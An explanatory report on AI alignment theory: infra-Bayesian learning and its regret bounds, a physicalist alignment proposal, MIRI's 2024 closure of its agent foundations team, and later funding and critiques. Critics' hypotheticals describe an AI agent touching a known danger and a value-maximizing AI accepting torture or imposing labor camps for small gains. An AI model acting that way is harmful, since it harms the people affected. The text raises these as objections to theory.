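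The agent can then learn which hypothesis is true in much the usual way. Suppose it also considers the hypothesis that the even bits are all 1. It bets on 0 at the first even position, then bets that each later even bit will match that one. If the even bits are 0, it has no regret. If they are 1, it loses $2 once and wins $499, for a regret of $3. The regret would be the same for a sequence of a million bits, whatever the odd bits are.

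Let M(*a*) be the set of distributions that hypothesis M allows after action *a*, and let f(*a*) be the lowest expected reward in that set. The best guaranteed reward over T rounds is T times the highest value of f(*a*), and regret is that amount minus the agent's expected total reward. Kosoy and Appel use the name Murphy for whatever chooses a distribution from the set. Murphy can choose a different distribution every round, knows the agent's policy, and may hold back at first to mislead the agent. Kosoy proved that agents can still learn any class of such hypotheses in which the world has finitely many states and the agent can, whatever Murphy does, always get from any state to any other.

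A set can also stand in for detail that an agent has no room to store. *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* (Gelb, 2025), a five-part introduction, describes an agent that merges many detailed states of the world into one rough state. The agent's hypothesis then includes everything the missing detail might cause, and the agent still has a guarantee about its performance in the detailed world.

The even-bits example explains the idea well but does not prove that people need infra-Bayesianism. Matolcsi notes that Solomonoff's prediction method also learns the even bits, as Tor Lattimore, Marcus Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane showed in 2011. But no computer can run that method, and the three researchers left open whether it also succeeds when the even bits are 0 only with some fixed probability. Their result concerned prediction, and an agent that acts in the world is harder to analyze. Matolcsi thought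 that learning such an obvious regularity should not require a hard theorem. Kosoy's list of alternatives to infra-Bayesianism includes extensions of the 2011 result and bounds that compare a learner to the least inaccurate of its hypotheses.

### Newcomb's problem

In Newcomb's problem, a very reliable predictor puts $1 million in a closed box if it expects the player to take only that box, and leaves the box empty if it expects the player to also take a second box containing $1,000. Under standard causal reasoning, the player should take both, because the contents are already fixed. Players who reason this way usually get $1,000, while those who take only the closed box usually get $1 million.

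Kosoy and Appel's original treatment lets Murphy choose the prediction, but gives the agent an infinite reward if the prediction is wrong. Murphy chooses whatever is worst for the agent, so it always predicts correctly. The agent's worst result is then $1 million if its policy is to take one box and $1,000 if its policy is to take both, so it takes one box.

This fails in a version where the box is transparent and the predictor fills it only if it expects the player to take one box on seeing it full. Even if the agent would do so, Murphy can have the predictor wrongly expect the opposite and leave the box empty. The agent then never sees a full box, so the mistake is never exposed, no infinite reward follows, and the agent's worst result is only $1,000. A little randomness fixes this, because if the box is occasionally full by accident, the agent has some chance of exposing the mistake, and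 even a small chance of an infinite reward deters Murphy. The theory needs a condition called pseudocausality, roughly that results don't depend on what the agent would do in situations that never happen. Gelb states a theorem that, under this condition, relates the best infra-Bayesian policy to the best policy for the original problem, and applies the framework to several other puzzles on which standard decision theories fail.

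One reader objected that Kosoy had inserted the infinite reward by hand, so the theory only returned the answer she had built into it. Kosoy answered that newer versions do not need the infinite reward, and that learning was the more important point. An ordinary reinforcement learner, which improves by trial and reward, can learn to take one box if it plays the original game repeatedly, but it does not reach the best reward in every game of this type. An infra-Bayesian learner provably does if the game is pseudocausal. This is an advantage over MIRI's 2018 decision theory, which usually assumed that the agent already knew how its world worked. The infra-Bayesian learner still does not have everything that updateless decision theory is meant to provide, and Kosoy suspects that no learner could.

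### How far the guarantees reach

The square-free pattern shows both what infra-Bayesian hypotheses add and how much an agent's behavior depends on having the right ones. Suppose the agent loses 10 points whenever a bit is 1, and one more point whenever it acts foolishly. If its only hypothesis is that anything can happen, Murphy can make every bit a 1, and the agent loses 10 points a round. About 61% of positions are square-free, so on the square-free pattern the agent loses an average of only 6.1 points a round, or 7.1 if it also acts foolishly. Because 7.1 is still less than 10, the agent can act foolishly on this pattern and have no regret.

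The agent can also be given the hypothesis that every bit at a multiple of 4 or 9 is 0, with no restriction on the others. Two thirds of positions are unrestricted, so a sensible agent can lose at most about 6.7 points a round. An agent that responded foolishly to the square-free pattern would lose 7.1 points a round, and a good learner can't have the resulting regret of about 0.4 points every round. The agent therefore has to respond sensibly to the square-free pattern, although none of its hypotheses describes the pattern completely. Matolcsi said the main hope of infra-Bayesian learning was that a manageable list of such partial descriptions could come close enough to every world the agent is likely to meet. He did not know how detailed the list would have to be, and doubted that theory alone could settle which lists are realistic.

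Matolcsi's best-known objection is that an agent can satisfy the regret bound while acting badly if its circumstances turn out better than its hypotheses guarantee. Suppose the betting agent also receives gifts of money that its hypothesis does not cover. In the worst case the gifts are zero, so it is still guaranteed only $500. If it happens to receive $600, it could lose $100 on bets that it knows how to win and still satisfy the bound. Matolcsi illustrates this with an agent that has learned that a hot stove burns its hand but expects the worst from everything else. When it stops raining and the agent finds a coin in its pocket, it is doing better than the bound requires, so it can touch the stove without violating the bound.

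An obvious repair is to add hypotheses such as "the stove burns, and everything else causes at most a certain loss on average", but this requires choosing a period for the average. If the period is fixed, increasingly long runs of good and bad luck will eventually contradict every such hypothesis. If the period is the agent's whole life, the hypothesis changes with the length of that life, and the definition of learning no longer works.

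Kosoy first replied that an agent touches the stove because it is exploring, and that early chemists may have looked just as foolish. Matolcsi said that his agent had already burned itself many times. Kosoy agreed that the bound doesn't rule the behavior out, but argued that a natural algorithm would touch the stove only if some plausible hypothesis made this worthwhile. She proposed a stricter requirement that would rule it out, then withdrew it because two hypotheses can both be true, one more detailed than the other, with no single policy that is best for both. She tentatively concluded that an agent with enough hypotheses can never decide that touching the stove is pointless, because there is always some way in which it might help.

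Her replies make the behavior less absurd, but an infra-Bayesian regret bound alone still does not prove that an AI would keep avoiding a known danger.

### The 2025 regret bounds

When Matolcsi wrote, the theory had plenty of definitions but few results about how fast an infra-Bayesian agent learns. Kosoy published bounds for one family of problems in 2024, and *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) gave a much more general theory. In its setting, an agent repeatedly chooses an action, sees what happens and collects a reward. The agent's hypotheses are sets of distributions, and the environment may pick a different distribution from the true set each time, in response to the agent's past behavior. One example is a household robot that can predict quite well how objects will move but can only describe a range of things that people might do.

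They built on the decision-estimation coefficient, which Dylan Foster and colleagues had introduced in 2021 for ordinary hypotheses. A good action either earns nearly as much as possible or reveals something about which hypothesis is true. The coefficient measures how much reward an agent can be forced to give up while learning very little. Appel and Kosoy's algorithm estimates what each action would lead to, and chooses actions at random in proportions that keep the loss small under every hypothesis it can't yet distinguish from its estimate. It then updates the estimate. They proved that regret over T rounds is at most

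2T × (the coefficient) + (total overestimate of reward) + 2T*δ*,

where *δ* is a small probability that the estimates go wrong.

The middle term is new. An ordinary learner with accurate estimates can't be far too optimistic, but here a learner can. Suppose the true hypothesis is that an action's reward is at least 0.7, and the reward is always 0.8. An agent that keeps predicting 0.9 never contradicts the hypothesis, but it overestimates the reward by 0.1 every time.

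Appel and Kosoy control both kinds of error with a simulated prediction market. Each hypothesis has its own bettor, who makes money if the hypothesis is true and the market's predictions conflict with it. A pessimistic bettor makes money when the market overestimates the reward. The algorithm sets the market's predictions so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. No bettor can keep winning, because it would eventually own more than all the money in the market, so the errors have to stay small. With 1,000 hypotheses and a 1% chance of failure, the total error (measured by a standard squared distance between distributions) stays below about 12, however many rounds there are. With a million hypotheses the limit is about 19, because it grows with the logarithm of their number.

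This is the same basic argument that MIRI used for logical induction, and Appel and Kosoy cite a paper by Garrabrant and his co-authors as one of three inspirations for it. Kosoy was encouraged that two theories from work on logical uncertainty fit together. Appel and Kosoy's paper shows that other researchers could use a 2016 MIRI idea nine years later to prove a result with explicit rates, which the original lacked. It is weaker evidence that the idea has spread, because Kosoy's work had long been close to MIRI's and MIRI helped fund the paper.

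The upper and lower bounds do not meet. If the coefficient shrinks with the square root of the allowed estimation error, the algorithm's regret grows no faster than T to the power 3/4, leaving aside the regret that estimation adds. Appel and Kosoy can prove only that every algorithm's regret grows at least about as fast as √T. For a million rounds, the two bounds are roughly 32,000 and 1,000, ignoring constants. The corresponding bounds for ordinary hypotheses are much tighter. Still, if the agent can make reasonably accurate estimates, the new bounds determine whether its regret can grow more slowly than T by some fixed power, and so whether it can learn at a useful rate at all.

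Appel and Kosoy also improved the best known bounds in two special cases studied earlier by other researchers or by Kosoy. In one, an agent learns through repeated episodes in a world with a limited number of states and an adversary that influences what happens next. The earlier bound on regret grew with T^(2/3), and the new one grows with √T. Over a million episodes, these factors are 10,000 and 1,000, although the new bound depends more heavily on the number of states. In the other case, the regret bound is now proportional to the number of dimensions needed to describe the hypotheses, instead of its square.

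The bounds are stated in rounds of experience and do not account for computing time. Appel and Kosoy's algorithm is not efficient, and they do not know whether an efficient one could match its √T bound in the repeated-episode case. The results therefore show what a learner could achieve with unlimited computing power, and do not cover the large neural networks that companies train.

### From the theory to an alignment proposal

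An alignment method also needs an account of what the agent should want. AIXI judges hypotheses by how simply they describe its own observations. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* contrasts this with science, where a theory is simple if its equations for particles or fields are simple, even though the equations for the colors falling on one person's retina would be extremely complicated. An agent like AIXI therefore tends to believe that it has a special place in the universe.

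In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (2021), Kosoy and Appel proposed a theory in which an agent has beliefs about the physical universe and the results of computations. A mathematical operation called the bridge transform determines which computations a given universe runs. The agent can then locate itself in the world by working out where its own program is running. Its goals can also refer to which computations the universe runs, instead of to objects in its current model. This offers a way around the problem Soares illustrated with the diamond maximizer, a machine whose goal may lose its meaning when it discovers that atoms have parts. The theory requires the controversial assumption that everything people value is a computation.

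Kosoy based an alignment proposal on this theory, first called PreDCA and later Physicalist Superimitation. The AI would identify its user as an agent in the physical world, infer the user's values and act on them. She described it as a hypothetical protocol and has put most of her effort into the foundations. In the year after the physicalism post, she worked mainly on regret bounds and made little progress on the open problems of physicalism.

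Matolcsi thought physicalism dealt with the most interesting questions in the agenda, but he considered the theory a failure because of its monotonicity principle, which under the original definitions means that no computation can have a value below zero. An agent offered an ice cream in return for torturing people for a very long time would accept, because the ice cream is worth something and the torture counts as zero. Kosoy knew this was a serious problem, and her best answer was that the universe is probably finite, so an agent that creates a hell gives up the chance to create something good in the same place. Matolcsi replied that such an agent might still put everyone on Earth in labor camps if this let it start colonizing space a little sooner.

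*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (Ogren, 2025) answered the mathematical objection with new definitions that drop the requirement. Marcus Ogren also considered that requirement the theory's biggest limitation. Matolcsi has a broader worry that these definitions don't address. He distrusts any plan for an AI that works out people's values and then maximizes them, because the AI may discover something about the universe that nobody anticipated and draw a terrible conclusion from it. He would prefer an AI with limited goals that reports the discovery and lets people decide. Kosoy answered that researchers should work out the mathematics before anyone builds such a system, and that doing so usually brings more understanding than philosophical argument.

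### Matolcsi's verdict and what has changed

Alongside his technical post, Matolcsi published a mostly critical review of infra-Bayesianism in February 2023. He had expected the long mathematical posts to solve many of the problems of embedded agency, but he found many definitions and conjectures and very few proofs that an infra-Bayesian agent has some desirable property that AIXI lacks. He partly excused this because the problems were hard and only two people had done most of the work over a few years. But he advised newcomers to spend some time on their own ideas before learning the theory, and to start with other alignment research unless they had a strong reason to choose this one. The mathematics was also difficult. Kosoy had told him that only three people fully understood the original posts, and he struggled to calculate even the simplest examples in infra-Bayesian physicalism.

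Matolcsi's deeper doubt was whether real AI systems would resemble ideal agents closely enough for the agenda to matter. He thought Napoleon, who had goals and sometimes changed his mind when he saw new evidence, resembled an ideal agent only in a weak sense. A better theory of ideal agents, he argued, would probably not have helped British generals predict Napoleon's movements or helped his schoolteacher raise a more peaceful man. Matolcsi expected the first very powerful AI to rely on a messy collection of rules of thumb, as people do, but to be stranger than people. Kosoy hopes either that developers will build AI on principles they understand, or that a theory of deep learning will show how real systems relate to ideal agents, but Matolcsi thought powerful AI would arrive before either happened.

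Matolcsi also hoped that someone would report in a year or two on whether the theory had produced more. It has since addressed several of his complaints. The 2025 bounds are the kind of concrete result he found missing, Ogren removed the monotonicity requirement, and Gelb's introduction lets readers skip the original posts, which their authors no longer recommend as a starting point. But nobody has yet given infra-Bayesian agents a good way to deal with traps, shown that they can learn rich hypotheses with realistic computing power, or connected the theory to a trained network. The guarantee still doesn't cover the hot stove. Most of the improvement since 2023 is therefore in the theory itself, and Matolcsi's doubt about its use applies about as much as it did then.

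### The people and the money

The group doing this work is small but has grown beyond its two founders. Appel now belongs to the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL). Appel and Kosoy thank MIRI, the Effective Ventures Foundation USA, the Survival and Flourishing Corporation, and the Advanced Research + Invention Agency, a British government body, for supporting the 2025 paper. ALTER, an Israeli nonprofit, offered a prize for progress on the agenda. *Infra-Bayesianism*, LessWrong's index of posts on the subject, has a September 2023 entry for the prize.

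In 2024 new researchers joined mainly through MATS, a training program for people entering alignment research, where Kosoy taught a group from the winter cohort. She released the lectures as videos that October. The *Learning-theoretic agenda reading list* includes posts from that year by other contributors on quantum mechanics and on how infra-Bayesian agents might bargain with each other. Its links show that in January 2026, a year and a half after MIRI parted with its own agent foundations team, Kosoy was inviting applications for another mentorship, this time through the research program PIBBSS.

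## How MIRI closed the agent foundations team in 2024

While Wentworth and Kosoy were developing their agendas, MIRI's leaders were losing hope that anyone would solve alignment in time. *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (MIRI, 2024), written by MIRI's new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, described 2021 and 2022 as years of searching for a plan that might work, after MIRI had given up the 2017 program as its main effort. The agent foundations team kept working through this period, but it stayed the same size and MIRI did not try to expand it.

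Yudkowsky wrote in late 2021 that the situation looked "incredibly grim" and that he saw no way out "through hard work alone". MIRI was pessimistic mainly because no one understood much about aligning a system smarter than people. It thought the field, including MIRI itself, had made little progress compared to what the problem required, and that most other researchers were studying side issues or assuming away the hardest parts.

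MIRI still had much more hope for a technical solution than for an international agreement to stop building such systems, because the obstacles to an agreement were so obvious. The team therefore spent these years at an institute that expected technical research to fail but saw no more promising option. By 2023 neither Soares nor Yudkowsky was regularly working on a technical agenda.

### The January 2024 update

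During 2023 MIRI became more pessimistic about research and less pessimistic about politics. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 impressed some of its staff more than they had expected, and made it seem more plausible that developers could reach very dangerous AI with few or no new ideas. When MIRI polled most of its researchers that fall, their median estimate was nine years until AGI, almost as long as MIRI had already spent on agent foundations. The mean was 14.6 years, partly because one person answered 52.

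Meanwhile, the public took warnings about extinction more seriously than MIRI had expected. Yudkowsky's article in *TIME*, which called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs, was the magazine's most visited page for a week. The heads of DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. At a US Senate forum that Bourgon attended, Majority Leader Chuck Schumer began by asking the guests how likely they thought an AI doomsday was.

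MIRI's new strategy had three objectives:

- **Policy:** an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understand it far better and can keep it out of reckless hands.
- **Communications:** explaining the danger to a broad audience, mainly in support of the policy goal.
- **Research:** a mixture of alignment research and work that would help with the other two objectives.

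MIRI would probably prioritize policy and communications. It wrote that such efforts also seemed "very unlikely to save us", but it thought every other plan it knew of was even less likely to work. When Soares argued in 2020 for leaving slow projects for faster ones, MIRI had no better project to move to, but by 2024 its leaders believed they had one.

Bourgon wrote in the update that MIRI was continuing its alignment research programs and expanding its research team. The update did not announce the end of agent foundations, but two footnotes showed how much the staff disagreed.

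In one of them Lisa Thiergart, who managed MIRI's research program, dissented from the overall choice. Thiergart agreed that MIRI could help with policy in the short term, but thought research was its greater strength in the medium and long term and should remain a substantial focus. Thiergart wanted MIRI to hire more empirical researchers and concentrate on technical work that regulators could use, such as safety standards, and thought careful technical arguments aimed at government advisers and AI companies were more valuable than philosophical arguments aimed at the public. This was only a partial defense of the agent foundations team, because Thiergart hoped to use its experience to develop theoretical frameworks for regulation, which is quite different from working out how an agent can trust its successor.

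According to the other footnote, Soares and Yudkowsky both believed that humanity should not be attempting technical alignment at its current level of intelligence. They wanted people to enhance human intelligence first, for example by uploading human minds to computers, and to leave alignment to the resulting smarter people.

That is a stronger objection than a shortage of time, because another 20 years may not help much if the people working on a problem aren't capable enough to solve it. Someone with this view could think highly of agent foundations as a subject and still see little point in paying anyone to work on it today. According to the footnote, hopes varied among MIRI's staff, so this view doesn't represent the whole institute's position.

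In the comments, one reader worried that MIRI would lose credibility if it kept telling the public that alignment was hard and the next few years then seemed to bring progress. A MIRI staff member replied that they were comfortable assuming nobody would solve alignment in time, and would be much less enthusiastic about government intervention without that assumption. The case for turning to policy thus depended on the same pessimism that later counted against the agent foundations team.

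### The June 2024 announcement

In April 2024, Harlan Stewart wrote in MIRI's newsletter that the institute was still supporting "various technical research programs". He also introduced a new technical AI governance team, which then consisted of Thiergart and Peter Barnett. MIRI hoped to expand the team to five to eight people by the end of the year.

Two months later, MIRI announced in its June newsletter that Garrabrant and the rest of the agent foundations team would leave at the end of the month and continue as independent researchers. MIRI said that Soares and Yudkowsky, who had set up and "sponsored" the team, had become increasingly pessimistic about "this type of work yielding significant results within the relevant timeframes" as AI capabilities advanced, and had moved on to other priorities.

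MIRI's stated reason for closing the team was about the speed of the research. MIRI did not write that the theory was wrong, that the problems were unimportant or that the researchers had done poor work. It called some of their work "stellar" and described the program as a true attempt at one of humanity's most crucial challenges. This praise is weak evidence of what MIRI thought of the work, because organizations usually praise departing colleagues. But the stated reason is compatible with thinking that the research was sound and would eventually have succeeded. MIRI did not say how many years it thought were left, how many the research would need, or what would have counted as a significant result.

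According to the announcement, senior leaders considered giving the team a different focus or making it an independent group under MIRI's fiscal sponsorship. In fiscal sponsorship, an established nonprofit handles the money and legal formalities for a project with its own funding. MIRI already did this for AI Impacts, another research group. Its leaders decided that parting ways "made the most sense", but did not explain what was wrong with either option.

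MIRI probably didn't close the team for lack of money. In *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, MIRI (2025) reported that large gifts in 2020 and 2021 had let it go six years without a fundraiser. It spent between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2024. A sponsored group with its own restricted funding would presumably also have cost MIRI little beyond administration.

One reader of the newsletter was surprised by the decision, arguing that a pause in AI development is only useful if somebody does the necessary research during it. A MIRI staff member answered that the institute still sponsored some alignment research and expected to sponsor more. Its leaders lacked "enough aggregate hope in Agent Foundations in particular" to keep supporting it themselves, although the staff member was glad the research existed. This answer goes a little further than the official wording. If MIRI was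 still open to other alignment research with the same deadline, its leaders must have thought agent foundations was less promising than some alternatives, which the deadline alone can't explain.

Another commenter at first thought the closure was a really bad move and drafted an open letter against it, on the grounds that this research might be critical and should be ready in case AI systems could soon help with it. After talking to the team, the commenter decided not to publish the letter. A separate organization would let the team raise money and choose its agenda freely, which seemed healthier to the commenter than staying at an institute whose leaders had little hope for the work. The commenter was helping the researchers find a fiscal sponsor, but the team had not yet agreed on a leader or a common agenda. Another participant thought the researchers shouldn't try to agree on an agenda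 and would do better to start with an umbrella organization for individual researchers.

A reader also asked for a postmortem on the agent foundations work, but MIRI does not appear to have published one. This matters more than for most closed projects because the leaders who ended the program knew it better than any outside reviewer. A technical postmortem could have covered which problems had turned out harder than expected and whether anyone had found a reason to doubt the approach itself. Outsiders have only a few sentences about timeframes and a staff member's remark about hope to go on.

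### Demski's account

Demski described the same events more bluntly in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (Demski, 2024), written a little over a month after he lost his job. He wrote that MIRI had "eliminated" the team as part of its change of strategy. He had spent much of his research time in the first half of the year on the discussions that led to this decision, and later on applying for grants and jobs. So the team's future was probably already in question when MIRI said in its April newsletter that it was still supporting technical research.

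He had no funding yet. He opened an account on Patreon, a website where supporters pledge a monthly amount, and commenters immediately told him he was asking for too little. One pointed out that he would need hundreds of people at his highest level to earn a salary. He added a $500 level, and somebody soon took it.

People inside and outside MIRI had told Demski he should continue roughly the same research, and he agreed. He planned to focus on tiling, which he now described more broadly as the question of when one intelligence can trust another. With an answer, researchers might know when an AI will preserve its safety properties as it changes itself, and when people are justified in trusting an AI. The changed AI could differ from the original in almost every respect, as long as it kept the properties that make it safe.

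Demski also criticized MIRI's secrecy. He accepted that some work should stay private, mainly work that could make AI more dangerous. But secret research gets less feedback, and he had the impression that this slowed it down significantly, though some people at MIRI believed otherwise. It was also unclear to him how secret results were supposed to help. The idea had always been that "something would happen" if the researchers came up with something good enough.

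If Demski is right, MIRI was partly responsible for the slow progress that its leaders later gave as their reason for stopping. His impression isn't proof, since nobody has compared secret with open research, and much of the program was public from the start. A MIRI employee commenting on the 2025 fundraiser thought people overestimated how much research the institute had withheld. Still, Demski had worked both ways, and he had resolved to work as openly as possible from then on, even inviting the public to some of his research calls.

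### Tiling after MIRI

Demski's finances had improved by January 2026. According to his *Understanding Trust Project Update* (Demski, 2026), grants and donations had paid for his research in 2025 and would cover 2026, and he was starting to raise money for 2027.

In the spring of 2025 Demski supervised four people in AI Safety Camp, a part-time research program. Two of them, Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport, became his co-authors on *Understanding Trust*, which sketched basic tiling results for agents that reason with probabilities. He had drafted the paper for the 2024 ILIAD, a conference on alignment theory.

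Demski wrote a second paper, *Communication & Trust*, for the 2025 conference. The first paper had treated self-modification as a special kind of action, with known effects that always work as intended. But a real machine can also change itself by accident, as when a robot wades into a river and short-circuits in a way that alters its thinking. *Communication & Trust* therefore gives every action some chance of disrupting the agent's computation. He called this an incremental improvement. It removes one unrealistic assumption, but the agents in the theory are still very different from anything a company might build.

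Demski now hopes to narrow that distance in two ways. According to *Abram Demski*, his mentor profile for the MATS training program, his main research should eventually produce advice for engineers who build systems such as language models. In a second, more speculative project, he tries to guess what that advice will be and turns his guesses into machine learning experiments that people could run now. By January 2026 he had found someone interested in trying a few of them.

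### Eisenstat's theory of concepts

Most of Demski's hope came from the work of Sam Eisenstat, another former member of the MIRI group. Eisenstat's theory of condensation deals with much the same question as Wentworth's natural latents, which is how a mind should divide the world into concepts. *Condensation* (Demski, 2025) explains the theory by comparing it with data compression. A compressed file is short but usually meaningless until someone unpacks all of it. Eisenstat instead asks how to store information so that people can answer questions while looking up as little of it as possible.

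Demski gives the example of an information desk with a shelf of notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps answer. When a guest arrives with one or more questions, the clerk fetches every notebook with a matching tag. The less text the clerk fetches in total, the better.

Suppose a question about fluid mechanics needs 100 pages and one about population dynamics needs 80. Both include the same 30 pages on differential equations.

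| Arrangement | Pages fetched for fluids only | For populations only | For both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in one notebook | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| Two notebooks, equations copied into each | 100 | 80 | 180 |
| Three notebooks, equations kept separately | 100 | 80 | 150 |

The third arrangement is at least as good as the others in every case, so the desk should choose it whatever mix of questions it expects. The separate notebook on differential equations is, in effect, a concept that the two subjects share. The mathematical version of the theory replaces notebooks with variables and pages with bits of information. For a series of flips of one biased coin, the shared variable is the coin's bias, and each flip also has its own variable.

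Eisenstat proved that if two people each organize the same information in a nearly efficient way, their variables will nearly match, and each can translate the other's concepts. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem gives a similar guarantee for a single concept, while Eisenstat's covers a whole system of concepts at different levels, including details specific to one item, which Demski believes natural latents leave out.

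Like natural latents, condensation depends on favorable conditions. Efficient arrangements exist only when the information divides up neatly, and information about many real subjects may not. The clerk in the example can also think for as long as necessary without penalty, so the theory does not yet account for how hard a concept is to use. But it is a substantial result on how an agent can keep its goals when it changes its picture of the world, a central question from *Embedded Agency*. Demski hopes it will soon let researchers define agency and corrigibility in terms that still apply after such a change.

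### Funding and a new home

The largest known award to any former member of the team also went to Eisenstat. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $593,000 for the Eisenstat Research Program among the grants that the fund's advisers recommended to the donor Jaan Tallinn, not all of them final. MIRI is one of two charities that would each receive half the money on the program's behalf. A year after deciding against sponsoring the whole team, MIRI was therefore prepared to do something similar for one researcher.

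Soares and Bourgon were among the advisers in that round. The published figures are totals for groups of advisers, so they don't show what either man thought of Eisenstat's application.

The same list includes $258,000 for Wentworth, $230,000 for Lorell, $140,000 for Kosoy and Appel's laboratory CORAL, and two awards totaling $244,000 for the Agent Foundations Field Network (AFFINE). With Eisenstat's program, this comes to about $1.5 million, or roughly 4% of the $34.3 million recommended in the round. MIRI was recommended for $1.6 million, most of it conditional on matching donations. Researchers in the field could clearly raise money without MIRI, though a lot of it came from one donor.

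The list has no award in the name of Garrabrant or of Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, his co-author on logical induction. Garrabrant has continued to work on theory, including research related to natural abstractions.

AFFINE resembles the umbrella organization that people discussed after the closure. MATS lists Demski as a research scientist at AFFINE. Its most visible activity so far has been a seminar scheduled from 28 April to 28 May 2026 at Hostačov, a country house near Prague. *AFFINE: a retrospective* (2026) describes thirty participants, most with a background in science or mathematics, and lists Demski and Kosoy among the mentors.

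The organizers believe that alignment research still lacks the right basic concepts, and that grants and short training programs push newcomers towards problems with quick, presentable results. They therefore told participants that nobody would judge them on their output, and that they were there to do ambitious theoretical work that couldn't be finished in a month. Participants taught each other, using an app where they could offer to explain a topic, and spent much of their time at whiteboards. People still kept trying to work out what the organizers secretly wanted, and one participant recalled a compulsory meeting halfway through at which the organizers told everyone to stop chasing visible output.

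Participants gave the seminar 9.1 out of 10 when asked whether they would recommend it, and a month later were still in touch with about seven others. These figures show that they enjoyed it and made useful contacts, but not whether it will lead to better theory, and the organizers advised against paying much attention to them. Because the seminar was designed to avoid short-term results, there is no quick way to test whether it worked. MIRI's funders had the same difficulty in 2016.

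AFFINE has far fewer resources than MIRI had. In Manifund's *AFFINE Event Prep* (2026), a request for donations, the organizers planned to pay themselves minimum wage for two months while preparing a second seminar for January and a longer fellowship. In the long run, they want a hub that can start and support several research organizations. Manifund records a $10,000 donation to the project.

### What MIRI staff said in 2025

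After the closure, a member of MIRI's communications team wrote in an online summary of the organization's work that it was still doing some alignment research, "though much less than before" (MIRI, 2024). In its December 2025 fundraiser, MIRI likewise mentioned a small amount of in-house alignment research. It expected to spend about $8 million in 2026, including about $2.3 million on research, most of it on governance.

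A commenter on the fundraiser asked MIRI which of its past projects had been great successes, which had failed, and how it could tell. An employee, answering in a personal capacity, called the agent foundations team a "slam dunk at the time". The employee said the team had produced a great deal of good research and that many of its ideas had become basic to how people in AI discuss agency. The employee thought a research push in 2020 and 2021 had also been the right bet, but said it had produced essentially nothing.

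The employee was answering a potential donor and offered no evidence for the claim about influence. Affecting how people talk about agency is also a much lower standard than helping anyone build a safe system. But the phrase "at the time" fits the official account from 2024, which was that the research had been worth doing but circumstances had changed.

When the commenter asked what MIRI had learned from its successes and failures, the employee could offer only some basic lessons and apologized that they seemed of little use. One was that a project has a chance only if someone with a clear and ambitious vision leads it. Garrabrant, Demski and Eisenstat evidently still had research they wanted to pursue in 2024, but Soares and Yudkowsky, who had sponsored the team within MIRI, no longer believed in it enough to keep it there.

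## Whether the method could have worked

MIRI's leaders closed the agent foundations team because they expected useful results to come too late. Some critics think useful results would never have come. In 2017, Dewey doubted that such theories would apply to advanced AI. Critics have since raised two other objections, either of which, if correct, would mean the team should have closed sooner: theorists who run no experiments can't find out when they are wrong, and deep learning produced AI systems unlike the agents MIRI studied.

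### Theory without experiments

In *Agent foundations: not really math, not really science* (2025), the researcher Alex Altair explained why he reads mathematics, thinks and tries to prove theorems instead of running experiments. Being asked about his experiments feels to him like being asked why he hasn't soldered a prototype. Ordinary scientists observe something and look for the laws behind it, but Altair thinks AI researchers already know the laws, which are the mathematics of computation and the learning algorithms. In his view, they don't know what follows from those laws, such as how many AI systems will try to gain resources whatever their goals are.

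Altair accepted that nobody could work out chemistry this way, because everyday observations fit too many theories of matter. But he thought that decades of living among agents had given him enough information about them. His precedent was the theory of computation, which Alan Turing worked out in 1936. Altair doubted that experiments had resolved any difficulty in Turing's paper. He thought Charles Babbage's contemporaries could have developed the theory a century earlier, without inventing the transistor, if they had needed it. Archimedes could not have, because nothing in his life would have suggested the idea of a computing machine.

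A commenter pointed out that Turing was trying to settle a problem in pure mathematics posed by David Hilbert, and that his practical work on computers came later. Altair replied that he was not very confident in his version of the history. Turing's paper still shows that a theory can be right about machines nobody has built, but it is no longer an example of someone developing a theory because engineers would need it.

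The longest reply to Altair came from a critic outside the field, who disputed the comparison between agency and computation. The critic argued that computation has a neat mathematical definition, but many other intuitive ideas have never received one, and agency may be one of them. The critic quoted an older argument about two groups of early astronomers. One group insists that planets follow a simple rule and guesses circles, while the other says nature is too complicated for that. The first group is wrong about circles, but its successors will find the answer. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, had replied to the older argument that this approach works for planets but not for questions such as what makes people happy, where experiments do better. In the 2025 discussion, Ngo said he had changed his mind dramatically and now thought people should treat even sociology and ethics much more like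 physics.

Another commenter thought the study of agency might resemble the study of complex systems, where researchers can prove some things but have to observe or simulate the rest. For example, an animal's energy use grows more slowly than its mass. Biologists had measured this pattern, known as Kleiber's law, before Geoffrey West and colleagues derived it from the networks that carry resources through the body, so the theorists had something definite to explain.

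The critic also argued that people remember the elegant theories that succeeded and forget the far larger number that led nowhere. Another commenter responded by listing concepts that began with thought, including Einstein's thought experiments about simultaneity, several of Galileo's ideas, information theory, Turing machines, and Erwin Schrödinger's prediction that genes are made of an "aperiodic crystal". This commenter added that people forget most experiments too, so the value of the successes matters more than how rare they are. The critic replied that those theories succeeded because scientists tested them and discarded other theories that failed.

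Both have a point, because the list mixes two kinds of success. Einstein and Schrödinger made claims about the physical world, which experiments later confirmed. Turing machines and information theory are definitions with theorems attached. Proof was enough to establish the theorems, but people learned how useful the definitions were by building things with them. The list is good evidence that important concepts can come from thought alone, but it contains no clear case in which thought alone showed that a concept about the world was the right one. Altair's example of nuclear physicists, who got the first reactions mostly right on the first try, doesn't show this either, because they had already measured how neutrons behave.

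### Humans and current AI as test cases

Altair wrote that he couldn't usefully experiment on existing AI models because they don't display the phenomenon he wants to understand. The critic answered that humans are agents in some ways and that current models are easy to test. The critic argued that a theory that explained nothing about either would be hard to trust when applied to the first very powerful AI, which might be just as messy.

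Altair then explained that by "experiments" he meant things like training a neural network, and that he constantly worries about whether his assumptions match reality. After a little over three years of work, he didn't yet have a theory that made strong claims, and he would not be surprised to need a few more years. Once he had such a theory, he would look for concrete ways to apply it. His position is consistent if researchers can use existing systems to test a finished theory but not to find one. However, a researcher who works this way may spend six or seven years on the wrong definitions before the first test.

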